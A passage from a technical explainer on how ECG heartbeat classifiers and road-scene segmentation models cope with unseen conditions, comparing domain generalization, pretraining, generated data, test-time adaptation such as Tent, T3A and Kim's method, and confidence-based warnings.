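3. Measure the changed model's error on the stand-ins.
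4. Adjust the original weights to reduce both this error and the error on the practice patients.

Let F(w) be the error on the practice patients with weights w, G(w) the error on the stand-ins, and α the size of the small step. The method minimises

F(w) + G(w − αF′(w)) ≈ F(w) + G(w) − α F′(w)·G′(w),

where F′ and G′ are the gradients, the directions in which each error rises fastest. The sum F + G is just plain training on everyone. The remaining term favours weights at which the two gradients agree, so that learning from some patients also helps with others.

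Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of the error is F′ = (1, 2) for the practice patients and G′ = (1, −2) for the stand-ins. Their dot product is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3. A small gradient step to reduce the practice patients' error would therefore increase the stand-ins' error, perhaps because the second weight responds to where a nurse placed the electrodes. The method pushes the model away from such weights.

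Developers can divide the patients in MIT-BIH in many ways to stand in for the target, but all the patients come from the same collection. A developer with images from one city has to create artificial domains first. In Schwonberg and Gottschalk's comparison, a meta-learning method called Pin the Memory averaged 42.0% on three sets of real street images after training on images from the computer game GTA5. The best method that started from the same network, a ResNet-101 pretrained on labelled photographs, averaged 48.0%.

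### Plain training as the standard to beat

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested many methods, including alignment and meta-learning, on seven image datasets, using the same kind of network and the same number of tuning attempts for each method. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average. Many earlier papers had reported larger gains, probably in part because of differences in networks and tuning.

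Results on clinical data were similar. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* compared eight domain generalization methods on medical images and patient records from several sites. On the images, no method consistently beat standard training, but some gave limited gains on the records when the researchers artificially introduced particular shifts.

In *Towards Domain Generalization for ECG and EEG Classification*, Ballas and Diou (2023) adapted methods from computer vision to heart and brain recordings and tested them on data sources kept out of training. Their own network did best on both kinds of signal. It passes features from several layers to the classifier instead of only the last layer's, so its structure probably explains at least part of its advantage.

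Road models have improved a lot since 2020, mostly for reasons other than alignment or meta-learning. Schwonberg and Gottschalk found that the best average score among methods using GTA5 images and a ResNet-101 pretrained on labelled photographs rose by only 0.9 points between early 2023 and the newest method in their survey. Networks with much larger pretraining reached 68.3%, about 20 points higher.

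*Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to separate the effect of specialized modules from that of stronger pretrained networks. Its system, SIFR, combines two pretrained networks and adds modules that suppress features sensitive to style. Trained on Cityscapes and tested on two other street datasets, SIFR averaged 73.0% with the modules and 70.9% without them, while the best ResNet method in the comparison averaged 56.4%. The modules therefore contributed about 2 points of the 17-point lead, and the stronger pretrained networks probably contributed most of the rest.

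Qian and colleagues measured gains of about 6 points on ACDC, which shows that special methods can beat plain training. But such a gain is hard to interpret unless the researchers tuned the plain network as carefully as the others.

### Varying the images at random

Domain randomization aims to vary the training data enough that the target looks like one more variation. Yue and colleagues applied it to images from a computer game, which come with exact labels. They used a translation network to repaint each image in several styles from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Repainting changes colours and textures but keeps every object in place, so the original labels still apply. During training, a penalty pushes the features of each image's repainted versions towards their average at several scales.

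The game-trained network described earlier scored 37.4% on Cityscapes with this method, up from 32.5% with plain training. A larger network reached 42.5% on Cityscapes, 38.7% on BDD100K and 38.1% on Mapillary, a collection of street photographs from around the world. None of these scores would be good enough for driving, but the method improved performance on real streets without using any images from the test sets for training.

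Repainting can imitate a black sky or a white road, but it doesn't hide a pedestrian behind fog or bury a kerb in snow. Schwonberg and Gottschalk also object to borrowing styles from ImageNet, because it contains real photographs. They write that using such data "circumvents the real problem of domain generalization by using proxy real-world domains", though they accept that it makes practical sense. A carmaker has no reason to avoid ImageNet, but an experiment that uses it can't show what a model would learn from game images alone.

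Randomizing heartbeats requires more care about labels. A developer can add noise or change the height of the whole trace without changing a beat's class, but widening a normal beat could turn it into one that a cardiologist would call ventricular. The developer has to know which changes preserve the label, and cannot learn this about the target from the source data alone.

### Starting from a pretrained model

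Pretraining gives a network general features before it learns the task. CLIP, for example, learned to match photographs from the web with their captions. A developer then fine-tunes the network by continuing its training on labelled examples of the task, such as street images with a class for every pixel.

Hümmer, Schwonberg and colleagues (2023), in *Strong but simple*, fine-tuned several pretrained networks on GTA5 images without any special method for distribution shift. All the networks in the table are large vision transformers. The scores are percent mIoU on ACDC's validation images.

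| Pretraining | Score |
|---|---|
| ImageNet with 21,000 classes | 43.5 |
| Segment Anything, trained to outline objects | 45.5 |
| CLIP | 51.5 |
| EVA-02-CLIP, with about 2 billion captioned images | 62.6 |

The choice of pretrained network changed the score by 19 points, a much larger effect than most special methods have achieved. The networks also differ in some design details, so the pretraining data may not explain the whole difference. The result also fits the finding about plain training, since the fine-tuning was plain.

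Fine-tuning can damage features that pretraining provided. Yun, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *SoMA*, tried to prevent this by changing only a small part of the network. Each layer has a table of weights W, which singular value decomposition splits into a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

SoMA uses singular value decomposition to write each weight matrix as a sum of terms. Each term is a simple pattern of weights, and its singular value σ measures how strong the pattern is. Deleting the weakest terms from DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without captions, mainly affected its ability to make fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds. Deleting terms of middling strength affected its recognition of objects identified by their overall shape. SoMA therefore trains only the weakest terms, and it also freezes the network's early layers.

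Yun and colleagues report 80.4% on Cityscapes after adapting DINOv2 with synthetic street images alone, changing only 0.58% of its parameters. But DINOv2 had an advantage on this test because its makers had used Cityscapes to select images for pretraining, so it had already learned from photographs chosen partly for their resemblance to the target. Hümmer and colleagues left DINOv2 out of their comparison for this reason.

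### ACDC scores by access to the target

The models compared on ACDC differ in size and pretraining as well as in their use of target data, so differences in their scores can't be attributed to target data alone. The table gives results on ACDC's test set, with all four conditions pooled. "Size" is the approximate number of parameters, in millions.

| ACDC data used in training | Model | Size | mIoU (%) |
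|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | HRNet | 66 | 75.0 |
| Images and labels | *LiDSeg* | 40 | 75.1 |
| Images and labels | Mask2Former | 107 | 77.3 |
| Images and labels | ViT-Adapter | Over 320 | 78.4 |
| Images only | HRDA | 86 | 68.0 |
| Images only | HeuSCM, built on HRDA | 86 | 72.9 |
| Images only | WA²Net | Over 85 | 73.8 |
| None | HRNet | 66 | 35.3 |
| None | Rein | 300 | 77.6 |
| None | VLTSeg | 300 | 77.9 |
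| None | SoMA | 300 | 78.8 |

The HeuSCM score comes from *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Hümmer and colleagues named their fine-tuned networks VLTSeg. This version started from EVA-02-CLIP, was trained on Cityscapes, and combined predictions from several sizes of each test image, which usually raises the score slightly.

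*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) gives the scores for Rein and SoMA. It lists SoMA among methods that adapt to unlabelled ACDC images, but this appears to be a mistake. Yun and colleagues, who introduced SoMA, define its training objective on labelled source images alone and describe the target as unseen. Schwonberg and Gottschalk also class the method, under its earlier name SoRA, as domain generalization.

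Target data are still useful, despite the results in the table. HRNet gained about 40 points from ACDC's labels. The models that used no ACDC data are three to eight times as large as most of the others and had far more pretraining. The choice of network also matters among models that used unlabelled images. With the same target images, HeuSCM scored 58.7% on the older DeepLabv2, 65.7% on DAFormer and 72.9% on HRDA. *ICM* reported the best 2026 result using unlabelled images, 75.7%.

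A fairer test keeps the network fixed. Shapiro and colleagues fine-tuned Rein on ACDC's clear-weather images, then repeated the training with real, labelled bad-weather images added. The extra images raised its validation score by 2 to 6 points, depending on the condition. For a strong pretrained model, labels from the target therefore seem to add several points rather than 40. However, the clear-weather images came from ACDC's own camera and roads, so the shift was already smaller than it would be with training images from elsewhere.

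SIFR is not in the table because Bai and colleagues report only separate scores for each condition: 83.7% in fog, 75.3% in snow, 74.2% in rain and 57.9% at night. These average 72.8%, compared with 69.6% for Rein. Rein's pooled test score is 77.6%, so these averages should not be compared with pooled scores. SIFR beat Rein in every condition, by between 1.7 and 4.7 points.

### Has a pretrained model already seen the snow?

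VLTSeg did not train on ACDC, but the two billion web images used in its pretraining almost certainly include snowy streets, fog and cars at night. The target was unseen only if it means ACDC's particular images, because the model's training probably included snow. Captions can also act as loose labels, since a caption such as "a car in the snow" links the word "car" to how a car looks in snow. VLTSeg therefore had more information about the target conditions than its place in the table suggests.

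Pretraining on images that include snow isn't enough for segmentation, however. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026), three systems built from pretrained networks without any segmentation training scored between 25.3% and 31.0% on ACDC's 19 classes. A network seems to learn from pretraining that snowy and dry cars are similar, and from labelled clear-weather images which pixels to classify as a car.

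VLTSeg scored higher than the HRNet trained on ACDC's labels, which took annotators thousands of hours to produce. Photographers around the world have already recorded common kinds of weather, and a carmaker can use a network trained on their pictures without sending anyone out to collect images in bad weather. For ordinary fog, rain and snow, it is no longer convincing to argue that a model must do badly because its developer collected no labelled examples.

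The opposing view is that pretraining has only moved the problem to rarer conditions. People often upload photographs of snowy streets, but rarely ones taken through a muddy lens on an unlit road. SIFR's low score at night is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because HRNet also did worst at night even after training on labelled night images, partly because dark images contain less information. A direct test would be to remove every picture of one condition from the pretraining data, train the network again and measure how much worse it performs. With billions of images, this would be expensive, and snow in the background of an uncaptioned photograph would be easy to miss.

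Both views can be right about different conditions, but a carmaker has difficulty knowing which conditions the pretraining covered. It can list the storms its own crews filmed, but it can't inspect two billion web images, and the company that trained the network may not have published them. A good score in snow doesn't show that the images included hail. Pretraining can therefore reduce the error in many new conditions while leaving the carmaker less certain about where the remaining errors will occur. It doesn't bound the error in an untested condition, because that still requires an assumption about the labels there.

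Pretraining on web images helps clinical models less than traffic-scene models. ECG recordings are much scarcer than photographs, and the pretrained ECG model xECG performed worse than a simple classifier on three of four databases.

### Generating the missing data

Developers can also try to simulate target data, most simply with physical formulas. The networks in *LiDSeg* learned from Cityscapes images with artificial fog, and one of them scored 53.5% on real fog in Zurich without training on any real fog. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 46.8% after training on unlabelled images of Zurich fog, though it used an older network. The fog formula adds information about how light scatters, which the clear images do not contain.

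Diffusion models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, can depict conditions that a simple formula cannot reproduce. Qian and colleagues first fine-tuned one on a single Cityscapes image so that its pictures would resemble views from a car. They then used language models to write detailed descriptions of weather, lighting and objects. The generated pictures had no labels, so the researchers treated them as the target and trained HRDA to adapt to them.

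On ACDC's validation images, HRDA scored 46.3% without the generated pictures and 60.2% with them. Wang and colleagues list 65.2% for HRDA when it adapts to real, unlabelled ACDC images, so the generated pictures provided almost three quarters of the gain from real ones. This comparison is rough because it combines results from two papers. Qian and colleagues also used ACDC's class frequencies to decide which objects to generate more often, so even this method used a little target information.

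Improvement slowed after about 1,000 generated pictures, and the score at night stayed below 40%. Generating more pictures is easy, but they add little once the existing ones cover most of the variety the generator can produce.

Generated images also may not match their labels. In real datasets people label an existing image, whereas many generators start with a map of labels and produce an image to fit it. The edge of a bicycle in the image may be several pixels away from its labelled edge. In *Do We Need Perfect Data?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained this way made errors on 53.1% of boundary pixels in bad conditions, compared with 29.1% of interior pixels. Starting from GTA5, HRDA scored 44.0% on ACDC's validation images. Adding generated images raised this to 46.1%, and a training method that concentrates on uncertain boundaries raised it further to 48.5%.

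Shapiro and colleagues built a longer pipeline. The CARLA driving simulator renders a scene in clear weather, then replays the same movements in rain, in fog and at night. A diffusion model makes the scenes more realistic, and a blending step restores regions that the model rendered badly. They used the resulting matched pairs to train another network to turn clear images into bad-weather ones, then applied it to real clear-weather images from ACDC. The original labels remain valid for the converted images. The training set for segmentation combined images from several versions of this pipeline with simple edits such as blurring and colour changes.

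The table shows Rein's validation scores after training on ACDC's clear images plus each kind of additional data, in percent mIoU.

| Added data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 57.8 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Simple edits only | 83.3 | 60.6 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Edits and generated images | 83.4 | 60.5 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
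| Real bad-weather images | 85.5 | 62.1 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

The overall score rose from 75.1% to 76.5%, but the largest improvement was in clear weather. Averaged over fog, night, rain and snow, simple edits alone did about as well as the full set of generated images (75.3% against 75.2%), while real images reached 78.1%. The pipeline also used 20 unlabelled images from each bad condition to match colours, so it needed some target data.

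Its treatment of snow shows the main limit of generated data. CARLA has no built-in snow, so the snow had to come from the diffusion model, which could generate it only because it had been trained on images of snow. A generator trained on snow can add it to unfamiliar streets, which may be very useful when the problem is a new combination of conditions. But it has no comparable basis for generating a condition absent from its training data, unless someone supplies the physics.

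Driving world models have the same limit. These networks learn from recorded drives to generate video that responds to steering and braking, so developers can test sequences of decisions as well as individual images. If the recordings contain no hail, any hail in the generated video is extrapolated from other weather. A segmentation model trained on that video could pass a test on more generated hail and still fail in a real hailstorm, and the developer would have no real images with which to detect the problem.

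A heartbeat generator trained on the training half of MIT-BIH can turn that half's 415 fusion beats into thousands, but they will all be variations on beats from the same 22 recordings. The added beats may help a classifier with this rare class, but they don't show how fusion beats look in other people. A simulator based on the heart's physiology could go further by delaying conduction on one side, moving the electrodes or rotating the heart in the chest. Each beat's correct label would be known because the simulation starts from a chosen fault. The designer would still have to decide which hearts and faults to include, and would need recordings from real patients to check whether the simulated beats resemble theirs.

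## Adapting the model after it is in use

A heartbeat classifier receives a patient's data as soon as the patient puts on a monitor, and a car receives images of a storm as soon as it drives into one. Not having these data before deployment may hardly matter if the model can adapt in the first minutes of use. Test-time adaptation is meant to do this without labels, whereas classifiers that learn from a patient's own heartbeats need an expert to label them for each new patient.

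### Three methods that need no labels

Many networks contain batch normalization layers. During training, such a layer works like instance normalization, except that it takes each feature's mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples instead of one image. It then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ × (feature − mean) / standard deviation + β.

After training, a batch normalization layer normally keeps using the mean and standard deviation from the training data. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed replacing these with the values for the target inputs and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Their method, AdaBN, is based on the hypothesis that a network's weights hold what it has learned about labels, while the normalization statistics reflect the domain. In a pilot experiment, these statistics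 alone were enough to tell almost perfectly which of two image collections a batch came from.

The statistics also depend on the mix of classes. Suppose a feature averages 0 for normal beats and 10 for ventricular beats, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If training batches are half normal and half ventricular, the overall mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 5.1. Normalization then puts normal beats near −1 and ventricular beats near +1, and the network can separate them at 0. Now suppose AdaBN recalculates the statistics from five minutes of a patient's normal beats, which have the same distribution as those in training. The mean becomes 0 and the standard deviation 1, so the normalized beats are centered on 0 and the network classifies half of them as ventricular.

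Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjusted γ and β. Their method lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability given to each class. A 50–50 prediction between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 prediction has 0.33. For each batch, Tent works as follows:

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation from the batch.
2. Make the predictions and measure their entropy.
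3. Change γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy.
4. Use the new values on the next batch.

Tent adjusts a model to make its predictions more confident, on the reasoning that confident predictions are more often correct. A network trained on computer-game images scored 28.8% mIoU on Cityscapes without adaptation, 31.4% with recalculated normalization statistics and 35.8% with Tent. But when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent also depends on the class mix, as AdaBN does, because it recalculates the same statistics.

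Iwasawa and Matsuo warned in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* that lowering the entropy of a model's predictions can bias it towards a single class. Their alternative, T3A, changes only the last layer, which holds a template for each class and picks the class whose template best matches the input's features. T3A labels each new input with the existing classifier and adds its features to a collection for that class. It then discards the least certain examples, averages the rest into a new template, and uses the new templates to classify. T3A raised a standard network's accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across four image datasets.

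T3A requires most of the labels it assigns to be correct, but it doesn't require classes to be equally common. If a patient has no supraventricular (S) beats in the first few minutes, every beat T3A adds to the S collection during that time is a mistake.

### A test on 493 patients

In October 2026, Kim compared all three methods with one of his own on Icentia11k, the chest-patch collection. The classifier had been trained on recordings from 43 people in MIT-BIH. Most of the 493 Icentia11k patients contributed two recordings of about 70 minutes each. Each method could adapt to the first five minutes of a recording, without labels, and Kim scored it on the rest.

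Before running any model on these recordings, he fixed the order of the statistical tests. He would first test whether his method beat the classifier without adaptation and, only if it did, compare it with AdaBN, Tent, T3A and two other methods, correcting for the number of comparisons. His method passed every test. The table shows arrhythmia macro-F1, the average of F1 on S and ventricular (V) beats, in percent.

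| Method | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.5 | 27.4 to 41.8 |
| AdaBN | 24.7 | 19.7 to 29.9 |
| Tent | 28.3 | 22.8 to 33.9 |
| T3A | 25.6 | 19.7 to 31.3 |
| Kim's method | 48.7 | 42.1 to 54.7 |
| Variant that moves only the normal template | 35.2 | 30.0 to 39.5 |
| Variant that moves all four templates | 44.7 | 37.8 to 50.9 |

The three established methods made the classifier worse. One reason is that 98.6% of the beats in the first five minutes were normal, while the network had learned from batches with equal numbers of normal, S, V and fusion beats. AdaBN and Tent both found about 92% of the V beats, but only about 15% of the beats they labelled V were actually V beats. They mislabelled many normal beats as V, as in the example above.

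T3A failed on S beats. At the error rates Kim measured later in the recordings, the unadapted classifier would label about seven normal beats and one real S beat as S in a typical five minutes of 293 beats. T3A would therefore build its S template mostly from normal beats. Only 5.6% of the beats it then labeled S were S beats.

The class mix only partly explains why AdaBN does worse than no adaptation. On recordings from MIT-BIH and INCART, Kim used the true labels of the first minutes to weight every class equally in AdaBN. More of its V labels were then correct, but it still scored below the unadapted classifier. The remaining problem is that a patient's classes differ from the training data in different ways. Normal and S beats usually reach the lower chambers through the same conduction fibres, so the patient's anatomy and the position of the patch distort both in similar ways. V beats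 spread by another route, so a correction learned from normal beats doesn't fit them.

Kim's method uses only the patient's normal beats and applies the correction selectively. It summarises the shape of each beat as an 8 × 8 matrix, and each class has a template of the same kind.

1. From the first five minutes, select beats that are not early and that a classifier based on rhythm considers probably normal. Keep the most typical 80%.
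2. Average their matrices to get M, the patient's own normal template.
3. Find the matrix A that turns the normal template P from training into M, so that A P Aᵀ = M.
4. Apply A to the normal and S templates, and leave the V and fusion templates where they were.

On Icentia11k, 99.8% of the selected beats were actually normal. The method therefore benefits from the skewed mix of beats that made the other methods fail, and it can be used before an arrhythmia occurs. The two variants in the table show why the choice of templates matters. Moving only the normal template caused many S beats to be mistaken for normal ones, while moving all four usually shifted the V template away from the patient's actual V beats.

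Kim also tested whether a developer could have prepared the correction in advance. A correction averaged over the other chest-patch patients gave only 0.5 points of the 14.1-point gain, so almost all the benefit on this dataset came from data that did not exist until the patient put on the patch. But on INCART, a shared correction gave 72% of the gain.

The adapted classifier still raised 59 false alarms an hour for S and V beats, down from 118. The score also leaves out errors on fusion beats, although the classifier can label doubtful normal beats as fusion when it might otherwise label them V. Kim's method labelled 4.4% of normal beats as fusion, compared with 23% without adaptation, and its score fell to 34.0% when he removed that class. He suggests treating a fusion label as "no alarm", which is reasonable for a monitor but would not suit a doctor who needs the exact type of beat.

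Adaptation did not help every patient. Kim could calculate a score with and without it for 451 patients. Adaptation raised the score for 272, left it unchanged for 92 and lowered it for 87, or 19%. The median change was only 2.7 points, so the 14-point rise in the pooled score is probably due in large part to patients with many abnormal beats.

Kim is head of AI at HUINNO, a South Korean ECG monitoring company. He used public data and did not test the company's products, but he adapted the competing methods to his own classifier. Fixing the tests in advance limited how far he could favour his method, though replication by another group would be stronger evidence.

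### Adapting to changing weather

A car drives through changing weather and light, so researchers test whether a model can keep adapting without being reset to its original weights. The usual test starts with a network trained on Cityscapes and shows it ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images in that order, several times.

In *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds with SegFormer-B5. The table gives the average mIoU over the four conditions, in percent.

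| Method | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Tent | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| CoTTA | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| CoTICA | 62.4 | 63.1 |

CoTTA (2022) keeps two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels each new image, the student trains on those labels, and the teacher's weights move slowly toward the student's. When confidence is low, the teacher averages its predictions over several altered copies of the image. Lee and colleagues' CoTICA sets a separate confidence threshold for each class in each image and gives more weight to difficult classes. *Dance Across Shifts* (2026) reports similar scores for another method in the first and third rounds, 61.7% and 62.1%.

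Tent's result is partly due to the choice of network. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* that SegFormer uses a different kind of normalization from the one Tent was designed for. But Tent also declined on DeepLabV3+, which uses batch normalization. Lee and colleagues ran a longer test on Cityscapes images with artificial brightness changes, fog, frost and snow. DeepLabV3+ averaged 37.2% without adaptation. With Tent, it scored 54.6% in the first round and 29.9% in the tenth. Replacing only the normalization statistics gave about 53.5% in every round, so the decline came from Tent's accumulating changes to γ and β.

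Two processes can cause such a decline. In error build-up, the model trains on its own mistakes. If it labels a wet sidewalk as road and trains on that label, it will repeat the mistake with more confidence. In forgetting, the updates overwrite what the model learned from the source data. *MoASE++* (2026) attributes Tent's decline on ACDC to forgetting, but error build-up would lower the same scores. Testing the adapted model again on clear-weather images would help show which process was responsible. *AcTTA* (2026) argues that researchers should routinely test for forgetting, because most measure only accuracy on the target data.

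CoTTA limits forgetting by occasionally resetting a random selection of weights to their original values. This helps little if the original model was poor. When Lee and colleagues started from a network trained on GTA5 images instead of Cityscapes, CoTTA lowered the network's average on ACDC from 37.7% to 35.8%, while CoTICA raised it to 39.6%. A model that is wrong about much of an image produces bad labels for its own training, so adaptation tends to work worst where the model is least accurate.

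Pretraining again seems to matter more than adaptation. SoMA scored about 16 points higher than CoTICA on ACDC without adapting to that dataset, though the networks and the selections of images differ.

The benchmark may also overstate the benefit of adaptation. All the fog images appear in one block, followed by all the night images, so the model has time to adjust to each condition. On simulated video with gradual changes in weather and light, CoTICA improved the score by only 1.9 points, from 49.4% to 51.3%.

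### Minutes for a heart monitor, seconds for a car

Kim's method calculates its correction in about 6 milliseconds, so nearly all of the five minutes is spent waiting for heartbeats. A hospital can usually accept that delay for a recording that lasts hours. A car at 60 miles per hour would travel five miles in that time and might have left the fog before the correction was ready.

Maharana and colleagues note that a car at highway speed covers almost 30 metres during a one-second delay. Methods that recalculate normalization statistics generally need batches of 64 or more images. At ten frames a second, collecting 64 takes 6.4 seconds, during which the car travels about 170 metres. That is farther than its camera can see in fog with 150 metres of visibility. Consecutive frames also show much the same scene, so they provide less information than 64 unrelated images.

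A segmentation model can adapt to one image at a time because each image contains so many pixels. CoTICA does this, but its teacher must process 14 altered copies of every image. If each copy took 30 milliseconds, this step alone would take 0.42 seconds, during which the car would travel 11 metres. The car could keep using its current model while the update runs, but the improvement would arrive several frames late. Faster methods exist. According to Maharana and colleagues, Hybrid-TTA reaches 62.2% on ACDC and runs about 20 times as fast as comparable methods.

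*Semantic Self-adaptation* (Bahmani, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) avoids forgetting by adapting the model to each image separately. The method makes scaled, flipped and grey copies of the image and averages the model's predictions for them. It then trains the model for a few steps on the most confident pixels, makes a final prediction, and restores the original weights. No error can carry over to the next image, but the car has to wait for several training steps before it gets a prediction for each frame.

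### The first exposure and the missing check

Even a fast method can't use data from a patient or storm before they arrive. Kim did not score the classifier on the first five minutes of each recording. In practice, a monitor would have to use the unadapted classifier for that time or give no answer. In 35 of his 973 recordings, those minutes contained no usable beats, so the classifier never adapted. A car entering a fog bank may encounter a stopped lorry in the first few frames, before its model has adapted.

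Someone has to check whether the adapted model has improved. Its own confidence is poor evidence, because Tent changes the model to make it more confident, whether or not its answers are right. Average accuracy can also hide harm to individuals. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a model that outlines the heart in MRI scans to images from another manufacturer's scanner. The average Dice score, which is F1 calculated over pixels, did not change measurably, but 58.7% of cases got worse. Most of these losses were small, averaging half a point.

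The harm was greater on ACDC's night images, where the researchers ran Tent with deliberately aggressive settings. Average mIoU fell from 19.4% to 18.2%, and the 57.5% of images that scored lower lost an average of 4.2 points.

To reduce such harm, Wang, Li and colleagues let the model adapt by one step and compared its new answer with the old one. If the changes were large or scattered, they went back to the original model. This reduced the share of heart scans with worse results to 20.0%, but the share with better results also fell, from 41.3% to 23.5%, and the average stayed the same. They had chosen the design partly based on results from these scans, and they needed labelled cases to set its thresholds. On the road images, going back to the original model equally often but at random worked about as well overall.

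Their signal could rank cases by how much of the changed area had become wrong, but no signal they tested could reliably predict which cases would lose accuracy overall. This agrees with the earlier example of two targets with identical inputs and opposite labels. A hospital can ask a cardiologist to label a sample of beats and use those labels to compare the adapted classifier with the original, though it may need to repeat the check if the classifier keeps changing. A car can run both versions of its model at once, but it has no label to show which is right if one marks a patch of fog as road and the other marks a person there.

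## How models fail on unseen conditions, and whether they give warning

A car on the road has no label to show which of two predictions is correct, but it can slow down if some signal shows that its predictions have become unreliable. A heart monitor can alert a nurse in the same situation. The harm from a wrong prediction therefore depends partly on whether a warning comes with it. It also depends on how many people receive the same wrong prediction at once.

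### What makes a failure dangerous

A silent failure looks like an ordinary answer. If a classifier labels a run of ventricular beats as normal, the monitor sounds no alarm and nobody looks at the trace. A signalled failure comes with a warning, such as a message that an electrode is loose. The patient goes unmonitored for a few minutes, but a nurse knows and can fix the electrode.

Some errors recur each time the same patient is measured. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen from light passed through a finger, using a formula fitted to volunteers. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the blood test showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. Repeating such a reading helps little, because the patient's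 skin tends to cause the same error again.

Other failures affect many users at once. Suppose 500 driverless cars run the same software, and each needs a remote operator 1% of the time. If they need help at unrelated moments, an average of five need it at any time, and 15 operators would almost always be enough. If they instead need help only during a kind of storm that occurs 1% of the time and stops every car, the average is still five, but all 500 need help at once. Some may be blocking roads that ambulances need.

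A missed hazard can kill someone within seconds, while false alarms do harm mostly because people learn to ignore the system. The model in Kim's chest-patch study still gave 59 false alarms an hour after adaptation, and few nurses would keep checking at that rate. A car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind, though this danger can be hard to demonstrate. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator ended its investigation because it had found little demonstrated hazard.

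Designers usually trade false warnings against missed or late ones. Suppose a car checks its camera once a second and wrongly reports poor visibility in one clear image out of 10,000. If those errors are independent, the driver gets a false warning about every 2.8 hours. A stricter threshold would make false warnings rarer but would delay or suppress some true ones.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

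The cheapest warning would be the model's own confidence, since every classifier already calculates a probability for each class. To see why this can mislead, take a classifier that separates normal from ventricular beats by width alone:

probability of ventricular = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = (width − 120) / 10,

where the width is in milliseconds. A beat of 130 ms gets 73%, one of 150 ms gets 95% and one of 200 ms gets 99.97%. If no training beat was wider than 150 ms, the classifier is more confident about the 200 ms beat than about anything it learned from. The earlier targets A and B, where all very wide beats were ventricular in one and normal in the other, would both get this answer with the same confidence.

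Large networks behave similarly. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that the confidence of ReLU networks, a common kind built from straight-line pieces, approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost every direction. The probabilities must also add up to 100% over the known classes, so a heartbeat classifier has to divide that total among its five classes even if the input is noise from an electrode coming off.

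Developers often check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but they can check this only on data they have. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that calibration generally worsened as the shift grew, and that good calibration on source data did not ensure the same on shifted data. Road models show the same weakness. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) found that newer networks were much more accurate under shift than older ones, but their uncertainty estimates were no more reliable overall.

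A model's confidence is still worth recording because it can be used to estimate accuracy on the target. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's accuracy on the source. The share of target examples above the same threshold then estimates accuracy on the target. In their tests, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier estimates. The method can alert a hospital to a month of poor accuracy, but it doesn't identify which beats the model misclassified, and it still relies on an assumption about labels.

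### Warnings and their assumptions

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. A common version stores the network's features for the training examples and calculates how far the new input's features lie from them. The score is a reliable warning only if the inputs the model gets wrong are unusual in those features. The 200 ms beat would probably get a high score, but a beat with a familiar shape and a different meaning in this patient would not. A new camera with a different colour balance might set off the warning on images the model handles well.

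Such scores can also miss inputs that any person would find strange. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018) trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image is. The networks assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs of animals and vehicles.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. When the networks disagree, it is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. Ovadia and colleagues found that, of the methods they tested, ensembles stayed the best calibrated under shift. But ensembles only give warning if their networks make different mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. If fog completely hides a pedestrian, all the networks may label that part of the image as road, and there would be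 no disagreement to signal the error.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels and comes with a guarantee. For heartbeats, one version works like this:

1. Take 99 labelled beats that the model did not train on.
2. Score each beat as 1 minus the probability the model gave its true class.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as a cut-off.
4. For a new beat, list every class whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

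If the new beat is exchangeable with the other 99, the score of its true class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. So at least 90% of the time, that score is among the lowest 90 and the true class is on the list. The cardiologist can take a long list as a warning that the model's prediction is uncertain.

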